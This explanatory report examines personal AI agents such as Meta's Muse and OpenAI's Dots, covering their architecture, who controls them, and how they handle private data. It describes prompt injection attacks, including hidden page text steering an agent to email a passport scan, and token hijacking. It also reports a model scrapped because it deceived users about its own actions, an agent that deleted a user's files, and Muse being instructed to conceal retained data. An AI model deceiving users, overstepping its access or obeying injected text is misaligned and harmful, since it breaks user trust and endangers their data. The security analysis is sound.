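# Large populations of AI agents acting for individual users, and who controls them

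## What would it mean for everyone to have an AI agent?

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one user, a person or a firm, with access to that user's accounts and data. It answers mail, compares prices, fills in forms, books travel and pays for things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. For years such programs were research projects or hobbyists' tools. In September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each released one, and the heads of both companies talk of supplying billions of people. If that happens, users will give the agents their orders, but a few companies will supply the models, the computers and the rules, so it is unclear who would control the agents.

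These agents mostly do clerical work that a good secretary could do, but few people have ever had a secretary. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried OpenAI's agent, called a dot, at its launch. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news summary of his account, it turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer about his company's new vacation policy and answered questions from his bookkeeper. To help with an insurance broker's form, it found the lease, looked through city websites and checked budget documents. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes similar household errands. A dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, look up the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, request the refund.

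### The parts of an agent

Broadly, an AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions towards a goal, beyond answering questions. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, a term from law and economics.

The model is the trained part, a very large set of numbers that takes in text and, by itself, can only produce more text. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, permissions, a schedule and a memory (a stored record of facts about the user, their preferences and past tasks). For the television, the harness starts at a set time and gives the model the user's standing instructions, some notes from memory, the latest prices and a list of available tools. The model's reply names a tool and what to do with it, such as opening the shop's returns page. The harness opens the page, adds its contents to the text and runs the model again. This loop repeats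 until the model's output marks the task as finished or the loop reaches a step such as a payment, where the harness stops and prompts the user.

Many harnesses keep the standing instructions in a plain text file, such as soul.md or agents.md, that sets out how the agent should behave and what it must not do without asking. MK argues in *Your AI agent will run your errands* that this file is central to every serious agent, because without it a language model will follow almost any instruction it receives.

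An agent's developer is the company that trains its model, and its provider is the company that offers the finished agent to users. Meta is both for its agent, Muse, and OpenAI is both for Dots. The roles can also be split between companies. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would underlie a rebuilt Siri, Apple's voice assistant, so Apple is the provider of an agent whose model is largely Google's work. Someone who downloads a free harness and runs it at home has no provider in this sense, though the model still has a developer.

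### Where the idea comes from

In 1994 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, proposed software that would behave like a personal assistant in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. Her group built agents that sorted mail, scheduled meetings, filtered news and recommended entertainment. The agents recorded what a user did in each situation and suggested the same action in similar ones. Maes saw two problems, competence and trust, and addressed trust by letting the user set two confidence thresholds. If an agent's confidence in an action passed the lower "tell-me" threshold, it suggested the action and waited for approval. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking.

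Nicholas Negroponte, who co-founded the Media Lab, popularized the idea in *Being Digital* (1995). He described a digital butler that knows the household well enough to answer the telephone and judge when to disturb its owner. He thought the butler's value came at least as much from knowing one person well as from general intelligence.

These early agents could handle only the narrow situations they were programmed for. Language models removed that limit because they can work with almost any email or web page. Developers still have to decide, as Maes did, when an agent should act and when it should ask. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that, according to Meta's executives, people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex, so Muse requires approval only for the more sensitive steps. Unlike Maes's mail agent, which ran on the user's own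 Macintosh, Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud.

### One company's agent for billions of people

A world in which everyone has an agent could take at least three forms, which differ mainly in who supplies the agents. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and controls Meta, described the first in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He opens by asking who will have access to "superintelligence", meaning AI with abilities beyond any human's, and what they will use it for. Zuckerberg argues that everyone should have it, as a personal agent that works around the clock on its user's health, career, finances, relationships and home. He writes that his own agent monitors his sleep and comments on his training. It also plans a recipe for him and his daughter to bake each weekend and orders the ingredients.

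Zuckerberg also promises everyone tools for making software and videos and for starting a business, a tutor with doctorate-level knowledge of every subject, and a chance to contribute to scientific research. Free versions would reach billions of people, and those who want more computing power would bid for it in an auction. Users would have a private mode that even Meta could not see into. He expects employment to increase over time, and he considers wide distribution itself a safeguard, because people with equally strong agents would keep one another in check.

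Zuckerberg complains that most developers use alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals it ought to pursue, to enforce one central set of values. He cites a leading model that refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school because it treated standardized testing as unethical. He writes that Meta's agents will share the user's goals rather than the company's, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Under this plan, Meta sets those boundaries. Its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. Zuckerberg says that neither he nor anyone else should decide such things alone.

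In the essay, Zuckerberg hopes for several leading developers whose models hold different values, and he promises that Meta will again publish some of its own models. But Meta's commercial plan favours a very large network. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 21 October, he told investors that "billions of Muses in a network" would get more done by working together, and that Meta wanted a large network as quickly as possible. Most people would pay nothing. Businesses would pay a fee on the purchases that Muse helps to bring about, and Zuckerberg expects this eventually to earn more per user than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's existing apps make from each American user. Muse is currently very expensive to run. He is counting on a tenfold gain in efficiency within a year, and until then the profits of Facebook and Instagram cover the cost.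 Few companies have profits that large to spend, which is one reason to expect that a handful of providers at most would offer free agents to billions of people.

The essay drew replies within days. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, Brandtzaeg (2026) objected, as the title indicates, to building the future around individuals alone, but did not dispute the promise to everyone.

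### Many competing agents

Nobody has written a manifesto for the second form, which arises if several companies attempt the first at once. So far, that is what is happening. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at the launch of Dots to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed on 21 October with a research preview of an agent named Claude Duet, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, so three of the leading developers entered the market within about six weeks. Google has Gemini Spark, and Apple has its rebuilt Siri. Among start-ups, Town takes work tasks by message, and Instinct, which is aimed at private life, had attracted attention in Silicon Valley by September.

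In such a market a dissatisfied user can leave, but how much that helps depends on what the user can take along. After a year of work, Kicker's memory would cover Newton's lawyer, his bookkeeper, his lease and the way he turns people down, and a rival agent without that record would have to start again. Competition also affects only what the companies choose to compete over. It may well lower the price of an agent or improve its manners while leaving every provider with the same powers over it.

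### Agents that users own and run

In the third form, the agent belongs to its user, roughly as a personal computer does. Ramesh Raskar, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, leads Project NANDA, a research initiative on the systems that independent agents would need to find, identify and trust one another. Walsh retells Raskar's example in *Who will own the AI agent economy?* A pre-diabetic 70-year-old woman in rural India tells her agent that she would like to attend a festival in a nearby city. The agent buys the train ticket, bargains for a hotel within walking distance of a clinic, chooses a menu that suits her condition and arranges for her to attend the events she would most enjoy.

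Almost every step of that trip involves another party's agent, so NANDA works on registries and verification more than on the agents themselves. Even an agent that its owner fully controls cannot book anything if the railway and the hotel do not recognise it. Raskar's model is the World Wide Web, where common protocols let any page link to any other without needing one company's permission. He warns against the pattern of office software and phones, where Microsoft's PowerPoint does not work well with Apple's Keynote and someone with a better idea for a phone must still build it on the existing networks.

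Raskar compares the present to the age of mainframes, the large central computers that only organisations could afford, and expects falling costs to bring something like the personal computer next. But he guesses that nine out of ten paths lead to corporate control of the agents, even though he has every reason to be optimistic about the alternative.

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, the latter from the AI company Nous Research, are early examples of the third form. Both are open-source harnesses, so anyone may read, copy and change their code, and both can run on a user's own hardware or on a cheap rented server. Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru whom MK interviewed, was tired of throwing out forgotten groceries, so he is building an OpenClaw module called Pantry Brain that scans barcodes, tracks expiry dates and reminds him to use things up. Another module summarises the previous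 day's important mail, and a third vacuums particular rooms on request. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026, and the project passed to a foundation.

### How many people have one

Muse is the most widely documented of these products. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. It has since expanded to Canada, Japan, Singapore and Australia, and it reached the United Kingdom on 24 November. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the competition regulator worked with Meta on its terms and conditions before the UK launch. Retailers such as Marks & Spencer, Argos and Sainsbury's joined as partners.

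OpenAI released Dots on 29 September to subscribers to ChatGPT's expensive Pro plan. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the agents need a lot of computing power and that starting small would show how people used them. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to the $20 Plus plan and to Europe. Faisal says OpenAI reached European consumers first, which is true of the European Union, but Muse had opened in Britain eight days earlier.

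People usually quote a figure of ten million for Muse, but it refers to two different counts. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had ten million downloads in the United States after forty days. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, treats Meta's own number as confirmation of this estimate. But Meta counted people in the United States and Canada who had set up an agent, and there were more than ten million of them on 21 October. The two counts can differ because some people may download Muse without finishing the set-up, while others may set up an agent on the web without downloading the app.

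Meta told investors that about a quarter of the people who have set up a Muse use it on any given day, which comes to roughly two and a half million people. They may not be the same people each day, so the share who use it daily may be smaller. More than a quarter of the people using Muse shop with it, and their average purchase is above $200. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives an earlier count, based on internal data from some weeks after the launch, of more than three million people who gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than four million who used it in some way. These figures differ because people can use an agent without prompting it, unlike a chatbot. For example, an agent may go through its user's mail all week without a single prompt.

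These numbers are small compared with the ambition. Meta's other apps reach 3.64 billion people a day, more than a thousand times as many as Muse did in October. OpenAI's December announcement about Dots lists plans and regions but not the number of users. Self-hosted agents, which run on a computer their user owns or rents, are even harder to count because no single company sees them all. A Reddit thread on Hermes Agent had gathered 276 use cases by May 2026, which shows the variety of its uses but not how many people use it.

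### Using an agent and controlling one

Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future*, an analyst's reply to the essay, objects that "access is not power". If Meta succeeded and three billion people had a Muse, each would direct an agent, choose which accounts it could open and tell it what to forget. One company would still choose the model, write the limits on its behaviour, set the prices and own the machines.

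The day before Dots launched, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots would run on the older GPT-6 Astra instead. This decision determined how every dot would behave, and the people whose mail the dots were about to read had no part in it. The decision appears to have been sound, but they would have had no part in a bad one either.

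Kurian has more control, because he can rewrite the program that runs Pantry Brain and no provider can withdraw it. But Google stores his mail, and a harness on a home computer often sends its requests to a model on a developer's servers. The developer can then alter the model or refuse the request. To avoid this, he would need an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and hardware strong enough to run it. A user can therefore control part of an agent while a company controls the rest, so the number of people who use agents is not a measure of how many control them.

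## Who can change or stop a personal agent?

Who controls an agent depends on which part of it is meant. At least six parts matter: the trained model, the developer's rules for its behaviour, the computer on which the agent runs, the harness, the stored credentials (passwords, card numbers and access tokens) and the user's own instructions. Even an ordinary request such as "rebook my flight" uses all six.

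Users have far more power to stop an agent than to change it, but telling it to stop may not be enough. Unless the harness treats "stop" as a command, it passes the word to the model as ordinary text, and the agent halts only if the model's next reply ends the task. Shutting down the harness or cancelling the passwords and tokens it uses works whatever the model produces, although neither can bring back an email that has already been sent.

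### Rebooking a flight with Muse

Suppose a user messages her Muse, in its app or through WhatsApp, to move her to an evening flight. The app connects to her own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, a walled-off share of a larger computer that works like a separate computer. Each user has one. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) describes a machine with two virtual processors, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage, roughly what a modest laptop has. Meta does not guarantee those figures to everyone.

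According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta divided the machine into two compartments. The harness, which Meta's engineers call Hatch, runs in an isolated cell with the user's files and the agent's tools. The cell has its own file system and a restricted network connection, and full administrator rights inside it do not extend to the rest of the machine. The credentials and the safety software are kept outside the cell. Muse builds its own tools and, in Sheasha's words, "edits itself", so it is one of the parties that can change the agent, but the cell limits which parts it can reach.

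To look for a flight, the harness combines the user's message, her standing instructions and some notes from memory, perhaps that she likes an aisle seat. It sends this text out of the machine to the model, which runs on servers that Meta's users share. A second set of models checks the main model's input and output for dangerous requests and for prompt injection, which is text in a page or message meant to make the agent obey someone other than its user.

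The model's reply names the next step, such as opening the airline's website and logging in. A separate process called Sentinel checks each step before anything reaches the internet. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel compares each outgoing action with the permissions the user has already given and, if none fits, sends her an approval request. It can also block an action outright. According to Axios, a permission can cover a single task, service or transaction, or expire after a set time. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that the agent logs in with surrogate tokens in place of the real credentials, so the password never enters the cell. If the evening flight costs $80 more, Sentinel holds the payment until the user agrees, and the payment service Link then generates a single-use card number.

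Meta has good reason to put these checks outside the model. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that Muse Spark, the model Muse launched with, is susceptible to prompt injection. If hidden text on the airline's page told the agent to email the user's passport scan to a stranger, the model might well comply, but sending the email would still require permission. However, Sentinel's protection depends on how specific the permissions are, so a user who has let Muse send email without asking may have let it send the passport scan too.

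This gives the user a fair amount of control. She can let Muse read her mail but not send any, disconnect a service at any time, tell the agent to forget something, and look through what Meta calls a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. But all of these controls are Meta's software. The agent cannot override Sentinel, but Meta wrote Sentinel and can change it. David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta, has acknowledged that the company could technically look inside a user's machine, although its policies forbid this. Meta promised a confidential version for later in 2026 that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds. Meta would then be unable to read her data, but it would still supply the model, the harness and Sentinel.

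Central control has the practical advantage of speed. In September, security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malicious software on a Mac could change an undocumented setting in Muse's app and capture the token used to control the agent. In his demonstration, the hijacked agent revealed the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Meta removed the setting within a day, so users did not have to find or repair anything themselves. Columbus also found that companies' security teams had no central view of what their employees' Muses could access. An employer may therefore have less control over an agent that reads company mail than either the employee or Meta does.

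The same dependence is more worrying when a flaw is hard to fix. On 27 August, less than two weeks before launch, Meta began rushing to fix flaws that could let an agent break out of its virtual machine. At least one of them could have given an ordinary user access to sensitive internal databases, according to Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*. One anonymous Meta employee told him that "half-baked protections" had gone out to avoid delaying the launch, and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. Koebler notes that a security push before a large launch is not necessarily unusual. Although the employee's account comes from a single source, internal posts that Koebler saw confirm the push itself, which continued after the product was out. People who signed up in the first week had no way to know about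 it, and their only option would have been to stop using the product.

### The same request on a self-hosted agent

Suppose the user runs OpenClaw or Hermes Agent on an old computer at home, or on a cheap rented server, and sends it the same message. The harness puts together the same kind of text and sends it over the internet to a developer's model, which she pays for by use. The model's reply names the airline's website. The harness opens the site, logs in and picks a flight.

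No company stands between this agent and the internet, and the only checks are the ones she has switched on. The passwords are usually on the same computer, where the agent can reach them unless she has blocked its access. If her rule about asking before paying exists only in the instruction file, it works only when the model follows it. MK's description of what such a file does includes the condition "if all works well", which is not always met. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

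In exchange, this user can change nearly everything. She can rewrite the harness, add a payment limit that the model's output can't override, or shut the agent down. She can also decline an update from the project's maintainers, though she may miss a security fix, while a Muse user gets whatever version Meta is currently running. If she rents a server, the hosting company can still switch it off.

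She still doesn't control the model. Its developer can retrain it, retire it, refuse the request or close her account. She can respond by pointing the harness at another developer's model, which takes a few minutes and keeps her memory and tools. Muse offers no comparable option. The new model comes with its own developer's rules, so she can choose whose rules apply but can't set them herself.

If her hardware is powerful enough, she could go further and run an open-weight model on it. Nobody else can then alter or withdraw her copy. The developer's rules still shape the model's behaviour, since they are part of its training, but she can train it further to weaken or remove them. The table compares the three arrangements.

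| Part of the agent | Muse | Self-hosted harness, rented model | Harness and model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Meta can change or withdraw it | The developer can change or withdraw it; the user can switch to another | The user can alter, replace or delete it |
| Behaviour rules | Meta writes them; the user can adjust some defaults | The developer writes them; the user can adjust some defaults | The developer's training persists until the user retrains the model |
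| Computer | Meta runs it and can shut it down | The user can shut it down, as can the hosting company if she rents | The user can shut it down |
| Harness | Meta updates it; the user and the agent can add tools inside the cell | The user can rewrite or end it | The user can rewrite or end it |
| Credentials | Stored outside the cell in Meta's cloud; the user or the outside service can cancel them | Stored where the user puts them; she or the outside service can cancel them | Stored on the user's machine; she or the outside service can cancel them |
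| User's instructions | The user writes them, within Meta's rules and Sentinel's checks | The user writes them, within the developer's rules | The user writes them |

The user's position is most similar across the three cases in her control over credentials. She can change her airline password or withdraw the agent's access in her Google account without help from Meta or any developer, and the agent can then no longer act there. The airline and Google can also block her agent, with or without her consent. The power to change how an agent behaves is distributed quite differently, because Meta can alter every Muse at once, while a user who rewrites her own harness changes only one agent.

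### Rules that users cannot change

No large developer leaves behaviour entirely to users, and OpenAI has published the most detailed account of where it sets the limits. This account is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how authority is divided. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them. Companies that build products on the models direct those products within the boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and those companies.

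OpenAI's Model Spec sorts its rules by who may override them. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor the companies building on its models can override, from defaults, which both can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this order of precedence essentially unchanged. "Root-level" instructions, which bind everybody, can come only from the Spec itself. A user can override a user-level principle by explicitly asking for something else. Guidelines are weaker still, and the context of a conversation can be enough to override them.

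In the flight example, this would let a user tell an agent built on OpenAI's model to stop warning her about tight connections, but not to find the home address of the airline employee who refused her a refund. The new version lists exposing private personal information as an example of what root-level rules are meant to prevent. OpenAI also moved one principle, controlling and communicating the side effects of an action, from the root level down to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets this, although it may make little practical difference given what users could already ask for. If rebooking the outward flight would cancel the return, the agent should point this out by default, but the user can now plainly tell it not to.

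The Spec also covers cases where the model's judgement differs from the user's. OpenAI wants its models to handle situations that their instructions do not address, so a model must judge what the user would want. But the Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may suggest that a user will regret sending an angry email to the airline, but it may not treat that predicted regret as her decision not to send it. Mowshowitz reads this as a duty to warn people and then let them make their mistake. OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions, and the model must support attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down. It must not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step to another agent.

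These are rules for training, and no separate program enforces them the way Sentinel enforces a permission. OpenAI admits that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) concludes that only actual use can show how closely they follow it. A developer's control over its own model is therefore incomplete. Meta also relies partly on training. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta trained its October models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, not to share private information without permission and to check with users before important actions. Meta still recommends that a human confirm anything irreversible.

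Microsoft's approach puts more weight on obedience. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. For example, if booking the last seat on a flight would break the employer's travel policy, the agent should not book it. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

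Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in October that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop one mid-task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, 2026). The word "authorised" leaves open who that person is. At work, it would normally be someone the employer appoints, so an agent can be under human control in this sense even if the person using it has very little control over it.

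The main argument for rules that users cannot override is that they protect other people. The airline employee never agreed to the user's terms, and somebody has to refuse on her behalf. The argument against is that a developer could use the same mechanism to enforce rules that merely suit it, or to impose its opinions on subjects such as standardised testing, the example in Zuckerberg's complaint. OpenAI writes that it does not want the benefits or control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few". Publishing the Spec lets outsiders criticise the rules, which has some value, but it doesn't give them a vote on the next version.

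### The Pentagon as a customer

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a very large customer, has brought the question of a developer's control over its models before the courts. It began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products it considers a danger to its systems.

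On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

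A finding of retaliation concerns the government's motives, so the California decision does not settle how much a developer's influence should worry a customer. The appeals court's reasoning on that question applies fairly easily to private users. If the Pentagon, with its lawyers and purchasing power, cannot be sure what a supplier will do to a model, someone who depends on a free Muse is in an even weaker position. But the case also shows why one might want developers to keep some influence. The limits Anthropic asked for would have protected people other than the customer, and a supplier with no say over its product could not have asked for them.

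### Who controls the developers

If a developer can change millions of agents at once, it matters who can overrule the developer. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes the unusual arrangement in Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to go public. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by a company of their own. Public shareholders will have almost no say. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they will keep that vote after doing so. Their control ends once the number of co-founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

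Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta while owning well under a fifth of the company, because his shares belong to a class with ten votes each. He has promised that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models. The directors may well take the job seriously, but he can elect and replace them, and outside shareholders cannot outvote him if he disagrees with their judgement.

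Under the structure that OpenAI announced in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove all the directors of the company that runs the business. The Foundation held only about a quarter of the shares at the time, slightly less than Microsoft. On paper, the Foundation's directors can therefore dismiss the management even if investors object.

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit, which then controlled the company directly, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff and Microsoft could make using that power too damaging. ChatGPT already had about 100 million weekly users,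 who learned of these events from the news.

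## What does an agent learn about its user, and who else can see it?

A personal agent with access to someone's mail, calendar and payments may soon hold more information about them than most of their friends have. The provider can usually read this information, and attackers, courts and the people the agent writes to may obtain parts of it. In tests published in 2025, leading models with access to such information often disclosed details the task did not require.

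### How the knowledge builds up

Serving a user does not change a model's trained numbers, so the harness has to keep anything worth remembering in written files. After a conversation, the harness prompts the model to note what may matter later and saves the result. Before the next task, it searches these notes by keyword or by similarity of meaning and adds the closest matches to the text the model receives. If a user mentions a nut allergy while planning a party, the agent may leave peanut sauce off a grocery order months later.

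At first, most of what an agent learns about its user comes from connected accounts. Muse comes with links to email and to Meta's own Instagram and Facebook, and Sheasha writes that it can build links to other services. An agent with access to an inbox can search years of correspondence on its first day, while a chatbot has little more than what its user has typed into it.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes what Muse records about its users, based on internal instructions that users can open in the agent's file browser. Muse updates its notes every hour and analyses the day's conversations each night. It keeps pages on the user and on people who appear in the user's messages, covering how they met, what they have in common, their disputes and the "tensions and alliances" among them. The instructions also direct Muse to infer goals that users "have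 not said out loud" and to record what kind of prompting works on them. One example reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Such a note could be used to sell the user something as easily as to encourage exercise. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings and said that Muse remembers what matters to people so that it can help them.

An agent can infer sensitive facts about its user by combining harmless ones. Suppose a woman's calendar shows an appointment every third Tuesday, marked only with a street address. Her inbox contains receipts from a car park beside a hospital. Her grocery orders have shifted towards ginger tea and plain crackers, and last week she asked her agent to find some soft hats. She would not mind a colleague knowing any one of these things, but together they suggest chemotherapy. She has never mentioned cancer to the agent, but its notes may now include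 it. If the guess is wrong, the agent may act on an illness she does not have.

Language models were already good at inferring personal details from people's writing in 2023, when Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich published *Beyond Memorization*. They gave models the comments from real Reddit profiles and asked for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. It had only public comments, whereas a personal agent also has access to its user's email.

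### Which disclosures are wrong

An agent can do very little without sharing information about its user, so secrecy is a poor standard for it. The woman in the example wants her insurer, but not her manager, to know about the treatment.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offered a better standard in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argued that information should flow only as the norms of the setting where it was shared allow. Describing a flow requires specifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or under a court order. Changing any of these can turn a proper disclosure into a violation. A patient who tells a doctor about a diagnosis expects the doctor to consult a specialist, but not to call the patient's employer.

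People usually keep such settings apart by telling different people different things, but an agent's memory stores information from these settings together. If the woman asks her agent to move a Tuesday meeting, the email to her manager needs only a new time. But the notes about her treatment explain the request, so a search of the memory could easily retrieve them. Whether the manager learns of the illness then depends on how well the model understands norms she has never written down.

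### Testing what agents disclose

Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, several of them at Meta, measured how much personal information models reveal in the wrong setting in *CIMemories* (2025). They invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each and gave models a range of tasks to do on these users' behalf. Each attribute was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. In the worst case, a model revealed 69% of the attributes in tasks where they were inappropriate.

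GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, had a violation rate of only 0.1% on a single task. Over 40 tasks, which a busy personal agent might complete in a week or two, the rate rose to 9.6%. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The same prompt produced different leaks on different runs, so a provider that tested a request only once could miss the problem. Instructions to protect privacy did not solve it, because models tended to respond by sharing everything or nothing. Models that leaked less also tended to leave out facts that the task needed.

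Keeping information private is harder when an agent must use it to get a result. *MAGPIE*, by Gurusha Juneja and colleagues (2025), consists of 200 high-stakes tasks in which several agents have to reach an agreement and the private facts bear on the outcome. None of the agents was trying to extract secrets, and they had explicit instructions about what to keep private, but GPT-5 still revealed up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%.

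*AgentDAM* (Arman Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks in working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a site for software developers. Each task came with background material, such as a chat or an email, that mixed information the agent needed with private details it did not. Agents built on OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic models all entered some of the unnecessary details on the sites, although adding worked examples of good behaviour to the prompt reduced this.

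These studies used invented users, and real people disagree about what a manager or a sister-in-law ought to know. The models they tested are also at least a year older than those that now run Muse and Dots, and Meta says it trained its October models not to share private information without permission, so current agents may well leak much less. But even an agent that rarely leaks information in any one message can disclose a good deal in a year if it writes thousands of them.

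### What Meta can see

At launch, Meta promised to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising business, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. It later told TIME that neither its advertising system nor other people's Muses receive a user's data. Meta can do without advertising revenue from Muse because it plans to earn transaction fees. But the promise covers only what Muse passes on, so a shop that sells a coat to a Muse user may still report the sale to Meta's advertising system, as many online shops do with ordinary purchases.

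According to Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, Meta may by default use people's interactions with Muse to train its models, and those who object have to find the setting that turns this off. Most people leave default settings alone, so Meta can probably use a large majority of these conversations. One risk is that a model can reproduce pieces of its training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Developers have since learned to filter such details and remove repeated text, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

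Muse also sends Meta what its instructions call "shared lessons", such as when a nudge is most persuasive. Each agent has to remove names and other identifying details first. But the agent decides what counts as identifying, which takes much the same judgement that models lacked in the tests above. A lesson about the only children's surgeon in a small town would identify her without a name. Meta says it uses the lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one user's machine to another. Turning off training may not stop Muse from sending them.

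Some data leaves the user's virtual machine in any case, including the text sent to the model and, according to Sheasha, telemetry (technical data about how the software is running). Singleton conceded that only Meta's policies keep its staff from looking inside the machine.

Meta says users stay in control because they can tell Muse to forget specific things. TIME found that the original message may remain in the chat after such a request, and that Muse is instructed not to point this out. If the fact also appears in a connected inbox, Muse could presumably learn it again. But users can read Muse's notes and export a copy, which is more than social media companies have usually offered people who wanted to know why they were seeing a particular post. It is unclear how many users will open the file browser to do this.

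*Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, presents the agent as a way of gathering as much personal data as possible. Meta's record makes the suspicion reasonable, but the fee-based business model gives the company a reason to behave differently this time. Users cannot check whether it does. Advertising, training and staff access all depend on policies that Meta wrote and could change, and by the time it changes them the agent's memory may contain several years of a user's life.

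### How outsiders get in

With prompt injection, outsiders can obtain private data from an agent without breaking into anything. In 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, called the conditions that make this possible a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, but a useful personal agent needs all three, since it has to read mail from strangers, consult its user's records and reply.

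Meta relies on Sentinel to limit the damage from such attacks and also pays outsiders to find weaknesses. According to Sheasha, the top reward is $300,000, with up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

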